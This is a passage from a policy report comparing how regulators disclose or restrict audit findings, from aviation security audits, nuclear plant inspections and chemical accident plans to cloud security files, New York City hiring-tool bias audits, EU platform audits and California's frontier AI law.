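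ICAO and the NRC both publish safety findings and withhold security findings, for a good reason. If an auditor reports that a runway drains badly, publishing the finding doesn't raise the risk of an accident and may lower it, because pilots can take care and the airport comes under pressure to repair the drains. But if an auditor reports that nobody guards a staff gate on Sunday nights, publishing the finding may show an intruder where and when to get in.

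The line between safety and security is not always easy to apply, because the same fact can matter to both. A plant's fire protection, for example, limits the damage from electrical faults and from arson. In October 2004 the NRC's commissioners let staff withhold everything that plant owners sent in about fire protection and emergency planning. Critics complained in 2015 that staff were still withholding such documents even when the owners had not asked them to. People who live near a reactor have good reason to want to see its emergency plans, and most of the possible emergencies there do not involve an attacker.

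How much a finding helps an attacker also depends on how detailed it is and whether the fault still exists. An attacker could use a report that a plant's north gate is open on Sundays, but would learn much less from one saying only that the plant had a security finding "greater than green", especially if the plant has already posted extra guards. The NRC generally requires a temporary safeguard as soon as its inspectors find a security gap, so it can name the plant at fairly low risk.

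ICAO is less able to do the same, because its unresolved concerns are by definition unfixed and it cannot send guards to a foreign airport. Naming the 11 states would tell passengers something they want to know, but it would also narrow an attacker's search from 193 countries to 11, even without revealing which weakness to exploit.

### What secrecy can hide

Secrecy also protects governments and companies that don't fix known faults. If a country's airports have an open security concern, its minister will not be asked about it on television. ICAO's totals give some reason to worry. The opening figures in this table are calculated on the assumption that a concern leaves the list only when a state resolves it.

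| Serious concerns | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start of 2022 | 3 | 18 |
| Added in 2022–2024 | 11 | 10 |
| Resolved in 2022–2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Open at the end of 2024 | 9 | 24 |
| Open at the end of 2024 and dating from before 2022 | 1 | At least 14 |

The last figure follows from the others, because even if all ten new security concerns were still open, the other 14 must have been at least three years old. Only one of the nine safety concerns, from 2018, was that old.

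Factors other than publicity could also explain this difference. A government may need years to buy scanners or regain control of an airport in a conflict zone, while a safety authority can sometimes suspend an airline's certificate in a day. States also dealt with 17 other security problems before ICAO posted them, so the list contains only those that took longer to fix. But the figures are what one would expect if governments felt less pressure to fix faults that voters cannot see.

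States also delay security audits more than safety audits. They asked to postpone about 30% of security audits in those three years. ICAO postponed 34 security activities at states' request, compared with ten safety activities.

Other governments are supposed to apply the pressure that the public cannot. Japan, South Korea and China did so in 2015, but over a safety concern whose technical findings they could read. For security audits, governments see only two charts and a warning without details, and some may have unresolved concerns of their own.

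American nuclear plants face closer supervision. The law requires the NRC to test their defences with mock attacks and to report to committees of Congress every year. The NRC sends the committees two documents, one public and one restricted to people who need to know. Committee members can therefore compare the published summary with the confidential results, but they cannot discuss those results openly. Even examiners with full, year-round access to Silicon Valley Bank left its problems unresolved, so a committee that reads one report a year may miss a plant that keeps repeating the same fault.

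ICAO could publish more about neglected security concerns without helping attackers much. It could list how long each concern has been open without naming the state or the fault. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the entry "one concern, open for six years", but a journalist could ask ministers at ICAO's next assembly why they had tolerated it. ICAO could also name the state once its auditors had confirmed the repair, so governments would know from the start that their delays would eventually become public.

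## Chemical accident plans and cloud security files: identified readers and logged access

ICAO and the NRC protect dangerous details mainly by withholding them from the public. American law lets anyone read a chemical plant's account of its worst possible accident, but usually only on paper, in a government office, after showing identification. The US government's cloud computing rules also require readers of security files to identify themselves, but those readers need approval.

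The chemical documents contain each company's analysis of its own plant, which it sends to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so they are not audits. They are relevant here because their access rules are unusually detailed and could apply just as well to an audit report.

### What the plants report

According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, about 11,500 facilities, including refineries, waterworks and food manufacturers, keep enough toxic or flammable material to need a risk management plan. Part of the plan estimates the off-site effects of a release, including how far a cloud could travel before it no longer threatened serious short-term harm and how many people live within that distance.

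Suppose a waterworks calculates that a chlorine cloud could travel three miles. Its "vulnerable zone" is a circle with that radius, which covers about 28 square miles. If 1,000 people live in each square mile, the waterworks reports 28,000 people in its plan. A real cloud would drift downwind and reach only some of them, so neighbours could overestimate the danger, but an attacker could still compare the figures from different plants to rank targets roughly.

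### The 1999 law

EPA originally meant to put the complete plans on the internet, so that neighbours and local officials would press companies to make their plants safer. According to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could search the plans anonymously for a target. EPA left the accident estimates off its website, but anyone could still have requested them in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them.

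Congress closed that gap in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the estimates from the public-records law for at least a year. In that time the government had to assess how much posting them would help criminals and how much it would encourage companies to prevent accidents, and then write a rule.

The case for release rested on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factories' emissions. EPA found that plants the press had labelled the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than other plants did. Critics replied that regulation and cost savings could explain the cuts. Heavy polluters may also have had more easy cuts to make. EPA's partial answer was that even plants with fairly low emissions cut them more if they had received bad press. But the register covers routine emissions, and publicity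 may work differently for an accident that has never happened.

The evidence for secrecy was also indirect. No terrorist had caused a chemical release in the United States. The Department of Justice cited two foiled plots and releases in Bosnia, which showed that explosives could turn a plant into a weapon. One critic complained of "greatly exaggerated fears of the unknown". Another pointed out that baseball schedules and stadium capacities would help a terrorist too. The agencies answered that a stadium is not itself a weapon, and that the plans also show how far the harm would spread.

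The Department of Justice and the EPA admitted that they could not estimate how many lives either policy would save or cost. They were cautious because a chemical release designed to kill would probably do far more harm than an accident, and because posting the estimates would help attackers immediately, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer. Neither reason includes an estimate of how likely an attack is. The agencies chose to let people read the estimates but make them hard to collect.

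### Inside a reading room

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) requires at least 50 reading rooms across the country. A visitor who wants to read about plants anywhere in the United States must show government photo identification, sign a sheet, and certify that they have not exceeded the limit of ten plants that calendar month. They can take notes but cannot photocopy or remove the pages. Some rooms do not store the files, so visitors there have to phone at least three days ahead and name the plants.

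The limit does not apply to plants in the area where the visitor lives or works, or to plants elsewhere whose vulnerable zones extend into it. For those plants, the visitor signs in and brings proof of a home or work address. The agencies added this exception after people complained that ten was too few for industrial areas. Of the counties with such plants, 82% had ten or fewer.

At the limit of ten plants a month, one person would need about 96 years to read all 11,500 files, while 96 people could finish in a year. A commenter proposed applying the limit to organisations, which would have made the work harder to divide, but the agencies said the law guaranteed access to every individual.

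Officials face stricter rules than visitors. It is a crime for an official to wilfully give the public a copy of the restricted pages, but officials may describe the contents at a public meeting. A company may also publish its own estimate, and by August 2000 about 1,000 plants had told EPA that they had released theirs without restriction. These rules make more sense as a way to prevent a searchable national database than as a way to keep each figure secret.

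Local emergency planning committees may show people the files for nearby plants without checking identification, counting how many plants' files each person sees, or keeping records. Some commenters called this a loophole, but the agencies kept it because most committees had files on few plants and little money for security checks. Whether people can use this option depends on where they live, since about a third of the committees were inactive or of unknown status in a 2023 survey cited by EPA (2026).

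People can enter an address in an online tool, without identifying themselves, to find out whether it might lie in a vulnerable zone. The rule also allows some technical details online, such as the wind speed a company assumed and the safety systems it took into account, but not the distance or the number of people at risk.

EPA now says that there are too few reading rooms, even in large states, and that they are generally far from the communities at risk. It gave no visitor numbers with that criticism, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rooms serve many neighbours or almost none. (EPA also gave the limit as ten plants a year. The rule says ten a month.)

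### The online tool that came and went

The rest of each plan, including the plant's accident history, never had the same legal protection, but EPA has repeatedly changed the rules for sharing it. A 2017 rule required companies to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked. EPA repealed this requirement in 2019 on security grounds. In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic releases were six miles or less.

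On 1 March 2024, EPA also launched a public website with a map and most of the unrestricted information. The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reports that EPA quietly shut the site down on a Friday evening in April 2025, after chemical industry lobbyists demanded its removal. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) argues that restoring the site would save lives.

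In February 2026, EPA proposed to restore the website without the map and to let people search only by county or facility name. Companies would no longer have to answer individual requests. Someone compiling a national list could still search every county in turn, but it would take longer. According to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, the website was still offline in July 2026 and the final rule was pending.

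EPA said in its proposal that it knew of no new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to crime. It also cited a database that recorded no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. This evidence is somewhat reassuring about the website, but it cannot show that publishing the accident estimates would be safe, because the government has never put them online.

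The information stayed public after the website closed because EDGI, a group that archives environmental data, had copied the plans in late 2024. Anyone can still search them on EDGI's *Risk Management Plans* page. A regulator can start with limited access and widen it later, but it cannot reliably reverse a decision to publish.

### Cloud security files

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for the cloud services that US government agencies use, such as email and data storage. An assessor examines the service, and the resulting file describes its defences and any weaknesses found. Agencies use the file to decide whether to trust the service with their data. One assessment can serve many agencies, much as one IOSA audit serves many airlines.

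Anyone can look up a service on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public registry. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026), part of a set of rules launched on 24 June 2026, also requires providers to publish a detailed list of what the assessment covered. If a company sells a certified storage service and an uncertified chatbot under the same brand, a potential customer must be able to tell from the public list that the chatbot is not covered, without asking for the security file.

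Access to the file depends on where it is kept. Older files are in a government repository called USDA Connect. To read one, an agency submits a request form signed by its authorising official, the senior person who decides whether the agency may use the service. Newer files are in "trust centers", websites run by the providers or by companies they hire. FedRAMP says it will no longer act as an intermediary, so agencies should get files faster and providers will keep control of sensitive commercial information.

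The change gives each provider more control over who reads about its weaknesses. Airlines have similar control under IOSA's consent rule, but a cloud provider that wants federal customers can hardly refuse to show them its file. Researchers and journalists have much less leverage because they have no contract to offer.

FedRAMP's *Authorization Data Sharing*, an earlier version of the rules, told providers to include enough information for agencies to make a decision but leave out details that would probably help an attacker. This limits the damage if a file leaks, but approved readers must rely on the provider's judgement about what is too dangerous to include.

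FedRAMP says its "Agency Access Inventory" rule requires a list of who has access, not a log of who used it. Other rules may require a log, as the security firm Coalfire wrote in *Inside FedRAMP's 2026 Preview* that the draft requirements for trust centers also emphasised access logging. Some trust center material can be open to anonymous readers, whom an inventory of approved readers would not cover.

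### Two reports from one examination

Private customers of cloud companies often ask for a SOC 2 report. SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports are a family of reports that accountants write under standards from their American professional body. For SOC 2, an independent accounting firm examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. The fuller version, Type 2, lists each safeguard, how the auditor tested it over several months, and what the test found.

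A SOC 2 report is meant for readers who know enough about the service to interpret it, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Companies usually ask potential customers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the report. A SOC 3 report covers the same subject but omits the detailed tests and results, so anyone may read it, and companies often post theirs online.

Suppose an auditor checks whether a company promptly closes the accounts of employees who leave, and finds that three of the 25 accounts sampled stayed open for a week. The auditor decides that other safeguards made up for this and gives a favourable opinion overall. Readers of the SOC 2 report see the three late closures and can ask what happened, while readers of the SOC 3 report see only the favourable opinion.

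A SOC 3 report tells the public that an audit took place, what it covered and what it concluded, and a SOC 2 report adds the evidence. Preparing both from one examination costs less than a second audit and gives the public more than a registry entry. But the SOC 3 report has the same weakness as a letter grade, because a company with three late closures can publish nearly the same report as a company with none.

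### The parts of a logged database

Audit results for AI could also go into a database with controlled access. Suppose an independent body holds Ostrey's evidence on Tern, the invented AI assistant for chemists, and lets universities and laboratories that are considering buying Tern see it. Such a database has eight main parts, and each can prevent some kinds of abuse but not others.

| Part | An abuse it prevents | An abuse it cannot prevent |
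|---|---|---|
| Eligibility: which groups may apply | A competitor applies openly to study Brackwater's methods. | A university employee reads the file on a competitor's behalf. |
| Identity: proof of who the reader is | One person opens several accounts under false names. | Someone with bad intentions applies under their real name. |
| Purpose: a stated reason for reading | A reader browses files that have nothing to do with their work. | A reader invents a plausible project. |
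| Conditions: terms the reader accepts | A reader publishes an extract and then pleads ignorance of the rules. | A reader accepts the terms and ignores them. |
| Viewing limits: how much one reader may open | One account copies the entire database in a night. | Fifty people each copy a small part. |
| Log: who opened what, and when | A reader opens a file and later denies it. | A reader photographs the screen, which leaves the same entry as ordinary reading. |
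| Review: someone examines the log | A stolen account downloads files for months unnoticed. | A patient thief reads at the pace of a normal user. |
| Sanctions: penalties for breaking the terms | A consultant leaks a file for a small fee, despite having a career to lose. | An anonymous leaker posts a file from a country where no court will act. |

Visitors to the chemical reading rooms do not have to explain why they want to read about a plant, so staff cannot turn them away for having the wrong reason. Access to SOC 2 reports depends heavily on eligibility and conditions, and many companies email the report to a customer who has signed the agreement. After that, no log can show who reads it.

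A log is most useful after a leak. Suppose a page of the Tern evidence appears on a website, and 200 people have access to the database. An inventory gives the investigator 200 names. A log might show that 30 of them opened the file before the leak, and a log of individual pages might reduce the number to four. If the database marks each reader's copy with tiny differences in spacing, a photograph of the page could point to one account, but a retyped version would not.

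Even then, the investigator has identified only an account, which someone other than its owner may have used. The page may also have come from Ostrey or Brackwater, which keep their own copies outside the database. A log can't rule out the auditor or the audited party as the source unless they too read the file only through the database.

Someone also has to check the logs. Reading room staff look for a visitor's name only on their own room's sheets for that month, so someone who has read ten files in one city could read ten more in another by signing a false certification. That is a crime, but staff in the second room would not notice it. The agencies decided against a national database of readers and planned to review a sample of sign-in sheets from several rooms.

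Such a sample would rarely catch anyone. If reviewers compared the sheets from five of 50 rooms, chosen at random, there would be a less than 1% chance (5/50 × 4/49) that the sample included both rooms where a visitor had signed in. A central log would catch every visitor who used the same name twice, but it would also give the government a record of what each visitor had read.

### When an approved reader leaks a file

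Several commenters on the chemical rule warned that visitors could copy the files by hand and post their notes. The Department of Justice and EPA acknowledged the risk but considered it smaller than the risk from official copies, because handwritten notes take a long time to transcribe and readers have less reason to trust them.

That answer works for the chemical files because much of the danger comes from having the whole collection. Notes on ten plants give an attacker ten possible targets, without showing how they compare with the other 11,490. In the Tern audit, however, one successful request for help with a poison could be dangerous by itself, so a limit of ten pages a month might do little good. The database should therefore leave out the 140 requests, even for approved readers, except those who need them to repair or retest the filter.

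A leak of the rest of Ostrey's evidence would be less serious. If Brackwater has already retrained the filter, leaking the Spanish block rate would mainly embarrass the company. Controlled access suits this middle category, where a leak would do some harm but letting many people read the evidence would do more good.

### Gatekeepers and friendly readers

Whoever approves readers can favour those who are unlikely to criticise. If Brackwater ran the database, it might approve a loyal customer in a day and leave a sceptical researcher waiting for months. Each delay could have an innocent explanation, and outsiders would see only the readers who were approved.

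The reading rooms largely avoid this problem because their staff have little discretion. A visitor with the right identification is entitled to read, whatever they think of the chemical industry. Where a gatekeeper has to judge a reader's purpose, someone other than the audited party should make the decision, as regulators do when they vet researchers under EU platform law. Written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would also help. The database's operators could also publish how many requests they receive and refuse from each type of reader. Academics would then have grounds to question the decisions if, for example, the operators approved 38 of 40 customers but only two of 20 academics.

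A company that can see the log of who opens its file may learn that a regulator has started reading about an old fault, or that a journalist keeps returning to the same page. It could then prepare its defence or put pressure on the reader. An independent body should keep the detailed log and tell the company only what it needs to investigate a suspected leak.

### Readers who stay away

Commenters on the chemical rule warned that requiring readers to identify themselves would have a "chilling effect", and the agencies accepted that some visitors might be reluctant to show identification. They kept the requirement partly because criminals also prefer to hide their interest. The check therefore deters both honest and dishonest readers, and an attacker with a clean record may mind it less than a neighbour who distrusts the government.

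The agencies tried to make the records less intimidating. Reading rooms file the sheets by date, do not index them by name except as privacy law permits, and keep them for no more than three years. They may use the sheets only to enforce the ten-plant limit or in an authorised criminal or civil investigation. A shorter retention period would protect readers better but would give investigators less time to connect a visit with an attack.

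The 2024 rule on requests to companies was less careful. It required plant owners to answer requests for information and to keep a record for five years of who had asked. A worker worried about a leaking valve might have had to put their name on a list held by their employer. EPA's 2026 proposal would abolish both requirements.

Penalties can also deter people whose job is to share information. Several local and state officials told the agencies that they feared prosecution and so had not asked for accident estimates that they were entitled to obtain and show to the public. The agencies replied that only wilful violations were crimes and promised more guidance. An official with no lawyer to consult might still decide it was safest not to look at the estimates.

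A database can reduce this problem by requiring names only for material that justifies it. With EPA's address tool, people can learn that they may live in a danger zone without first visiting a reading room. For Tern, anyone could read that the filter was weaker in Spanish, and only readers who wanted the test records would have to identify themselves. The body running the database could count how many people abandoned an application when asked for identification. A high number would be a warning that the checks were keeping readers out, although the count would not explain why people gave up.

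## AI hiring tools and online platforms: laws that require audits to be published

New York City requires employers to publish audit results for the AI tools they use in hiring, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to publish theirs. In both places, the company hires the auditor and posts the results online, where anyone can read them.

### Which hiring tools need an audit

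New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection put the rules into effect on 5 July 2023. Under the city's *Requirements for automated employment decision tools*, an employer may screen candidates with such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses.

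The department's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), narrow the definition. A tool that scores or ranks candidates counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two shops use the same program to score CVs, and one interviews everyone who scores above 70 while the other gives the score the same weight as a manager's opinion, only the first needs an audit. Outsiders can't tell how either shop uses the score, so they can't tell which one needs the audit.

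### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose Pellwick, an invented retailer, uses a tool to decide whom to interview. Pellwick knows the sex of 200 applicants but not of another 25.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
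| Women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 45/50, or 0.90. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. The auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include the group's size, its selection rate and the reason for the omission.

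Pellwick must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in unknown categories, and the date it began using the tool. It must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It does not have to publish the rest of the audit.

The city sets no minimum ratio. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Pellwick could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, but anyone suing it for discrimination could use that ratio as evidence.

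For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference near the top. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. But if Pellwick interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### Looking for the audits

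*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these summaries. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, which may have raised the count.

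The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some might not use a covered tool, might have decided that their tool fell outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. Others might never have heard of the law, might have hidden the audit deep in their website, or might have decided not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others should have.

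The employers' replies show how much depends on their own judgement. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Its missing audit was therefore a sign that the law had changed its behaviour.

A job seeker who finds no audit can't tell whether one exists, so an employer with a poor, unpublished audit looks the same as an employer that doesn't use an AI hiring tool. An airline's partners, by contrast, can see from a registry that a safety report exists.

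Employers may have a financial reason not to publish audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

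### What the posted audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, and they suspected that employers with worse results were keeping them private. The results in a later and larger collection were less favourable. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted between July 2023 and November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The share of all ratios below 0.8 could be much smaller, because an audit can contain dozens of them, but many companies did post results that could embarrass them.

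Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratios could change if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If Pellwick's 25 unknown applicants were all women and the tool had selected none of them, the selection rate for women would be 45/125, or 36%, and their ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. If the tool had selected all 25, their rate would be 56%, higher than the men's.

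On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. These calculations don't show that any tool discriminates, but they do show that a posted ratio of 0.9 may not rule it out.

Readers often could not tell whose applicants an audit described. The rules let employers pool their data, and the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. A job seeker reading JetBlue's audit might learn mostly about applicants to other companies. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and at least one auditor generated the scores at random.

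The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding them, and some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with one from 2024. An employer that had stopped using its tool would not need a second audit, so the 12 missing matches are another case of null compliance.

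### The city checks the employers that published

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

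The department had also checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not confirmed violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain where the 32 names came from: Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed them as companies that had published audits. The city was therefore checking only employers that had posted something, while an employer that had posted nothing escaped this review altogether. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

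The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it would have had little evidence even if violations were common, because job seekers can't recognise a violation and most of the test complaints got lost. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected a proposal to look for violations without waiting for complaints, although the Comptroller said the law allowed this.

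The department has since become more active under a new commissioner. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. A regulator that could demand such lists would learn which audits were missing, but the public still wouldn't have that information.

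### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online services, including how they moderate content, label advertising and protect users. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google Search, X and Wikipedia. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services by name.

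Article 37 of the Act requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the service has met its legal obligations and any voluntary commitments under the Act's codes of conduct. According to Google's response to an audit (2025), the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation.

A platform with an unfavourable opinion has one month to answer the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report. It must say what it has done about each one, or why it has not followed it and what it will do instead. Article 42 requires the platform to send the audit and implementation reports promptly to the Commission and its national regulator, and to publish them within three months of receiving the audit. The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation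 reports* adds that platforms must publish their assessments of the risks they pose to society and what they are doing about those risks.

For example, a platform that received its audit on 28 August 2024 had until 28 September to respond with an implementation report and until 28 November to publish both reports. This is much shorter than the 12 months the American accounting regulator allows for remediation, and it gives a platform little time to fix problems before the public reads about them. The implementation report helps because readers see the faults and the proposed remedies together.

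### What platforms may remove

Article 42 lets a platform remove information from the public version if it believes publication might reveal confidential information about the platform or its users, create significant weaknesses in the service's security, undermine public security, or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator still get the complete report, along with the platform's reasons for each removal.

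Suppose an auditor finds that an online marketplace fails to block fake medicines when sellers misspell the names in certain ways. The marketplace could remove the list of misspellings, which other sellers might copy, and still publish the finding that its filter misses fake medicines. If it removed the finding too, regulators but not customers could see that it had removed more than safety required.

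Unlike American government auditors, the platform does not have to tell readers why it redacted material. Google labels its published response a "Non-Confidential Version", from which readers can tell that a fuller version may exist, but not how much is missing. Outsiders therefore have a much harder time measuring the extent of redaction than the share of negative opinions.

### Two rounds of published audits

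In the first round of audits, due in November 2024, all of the 19 services except Wikipedia received negative reports, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article in the Dutch journal *Compact*. In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received negative reports, according to *Compact*'s *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Stripchat, a pornography site, received that round's only fully positive opinion.

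These audits show that companies will publish bad news about themselves when the law requires it, even if they paid for the audit. But a negative label reveals little about how serious the problems are, because it covers both adverse opinions and qualified ones, in which the auditor is broadly satisfied but has found particular faults. When nearly every platform gets the same label, just as nearly every San Diego restaurant got an A, readers have to turn to the detailed findings.

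The detailed findings are hard to compare. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the 19 reports from the first round and found large differences in how platforms carried out their duty to publish data about themselves. Financial auditors have had decades to develop common standards, but platforms still use different formats and measures, so two that both report removing a million posts may have counted different things.

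The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users label paid promotions so that others can see them. *DSA Audits*, by the DSA Observatory, a research project that follows the Act, compared the audits of eight platforms and found that they documented compliance with even this narrow obligation in very different ways. If one platform's audit lists more faults, the platform may be worse or its auditor may be more thorough.

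DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that auditors left unjustified gaps and seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess the wider risks of recommender systems. Some reports did reveal the benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves, which is useful because a positive opinion means little if the platform chose an easy target.

Platforms can also respond to a critical audit by changing auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes how X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO. FTI had been more critical than its competitors, including on matters that the Commission was already investigating. A company may have other reasons to change auditors, and the Act limits how long one firm may keep the same client. But other auditors may conclude that criticism will lose them clients. Publication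 at least lets outsiders notice the change and compare the two firms' reports.

There is little sign yet that publication improves how the platforms handle risks. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the first two sets of risk assessments, which the platforms publish alongside the audits, and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and dealt with threats to elections and public debate. But two rounds are too few to judge the Act, and a platform could change its practices without describing them better.

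### Researchers who can check the data

Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers study some of a platform's internal data, so they can test the auditor's account of the platform for themselves. This vetted access does not extend to the passages that the platform has removed from its audit report.

A university team studying whether a video platform's recommendations lead teenagers towards material about extreme dieting can apply to a national regulator for the platform's data. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.

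If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A platform that asks for a change must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator decides whether to accept the proposal, so a platform cannot reject a team simply because it expects criticism.

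The detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* identifies researcher access as an emerging concern for regulators. A separate rule requires platforms to give researchers access to data that is already public, without this approval process. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. Platforms that resist sharing public data will probably resist sharing internal data even more.

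The approval process also leaves out some useful readers. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) argued that non-governmental organisations and investigative journalists should have access too. Without it, a journalist could report an approved team's findings but could not choose what the team investigates. They also noted that the EU's AI Act gives researchers no similar right to study AI systems.

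### Who can tell that an audit is missing

The EU's public list of designated services lets anyone check for missing audits. KPMG (2025) counted 19 services designated in 2023 and six designated in 2024, which owed their first audit in the following round. Of these 25 services, 23 published reports in late 2025. Compact identified the other two as Temu and XNXX.com. A missing report may only be late, but journalists know which company to ask about it, and regulators cannot claim that they didn't notice.

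New York has no such list, so the students who found 373 employers without a posted audit could not tell whether the law required any of them to post one. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover every tool that scores or ranks candidates, however much weight the employer gives the result. They also want the audits collected in one public place, as do Gerchick and colleagues, who want old versions kept there too.

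A public collection would make the existing audits easier to find, but readers still could not tell why an employer was missing from it. To learn that, the city would need to ask every employer above a certain size to declare each year which hiring tools it uses and why it considers any of them exempt. Employers could still lie, but the city could investigate a false declaration. Employers that use no such tools would also have to file, though their declaration could be a single line.

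Readers can tell from the EU's list when a report is missing, but not when a platform has cut a passage from one. If a platform removes an embarrassing finding and calls it confidential, only the regulators can compare the public report with the full one. The Commission could require platforms to mark each removal in the public report and state its length and which of the four grounds applies. Readers would then know, for example, that a platform had removed three pages from the section on child safety, even though they could not read them.

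## Laws on the most capable AI models: public summaries and confidential reports

Unlike New York City's hiring law and the EU's platform law, most laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, don't require an outsider to examine the company. California and New York require developers to publish their own summaries of the risks and to send further reports to a government office in confidence. The EU does much the same through a voluntary code. Only Illinois will require developers to publish an independent audit, starting in 2028.

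### California: a public summary and a private one

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

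A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to post the new version and justify the change. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer's report only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

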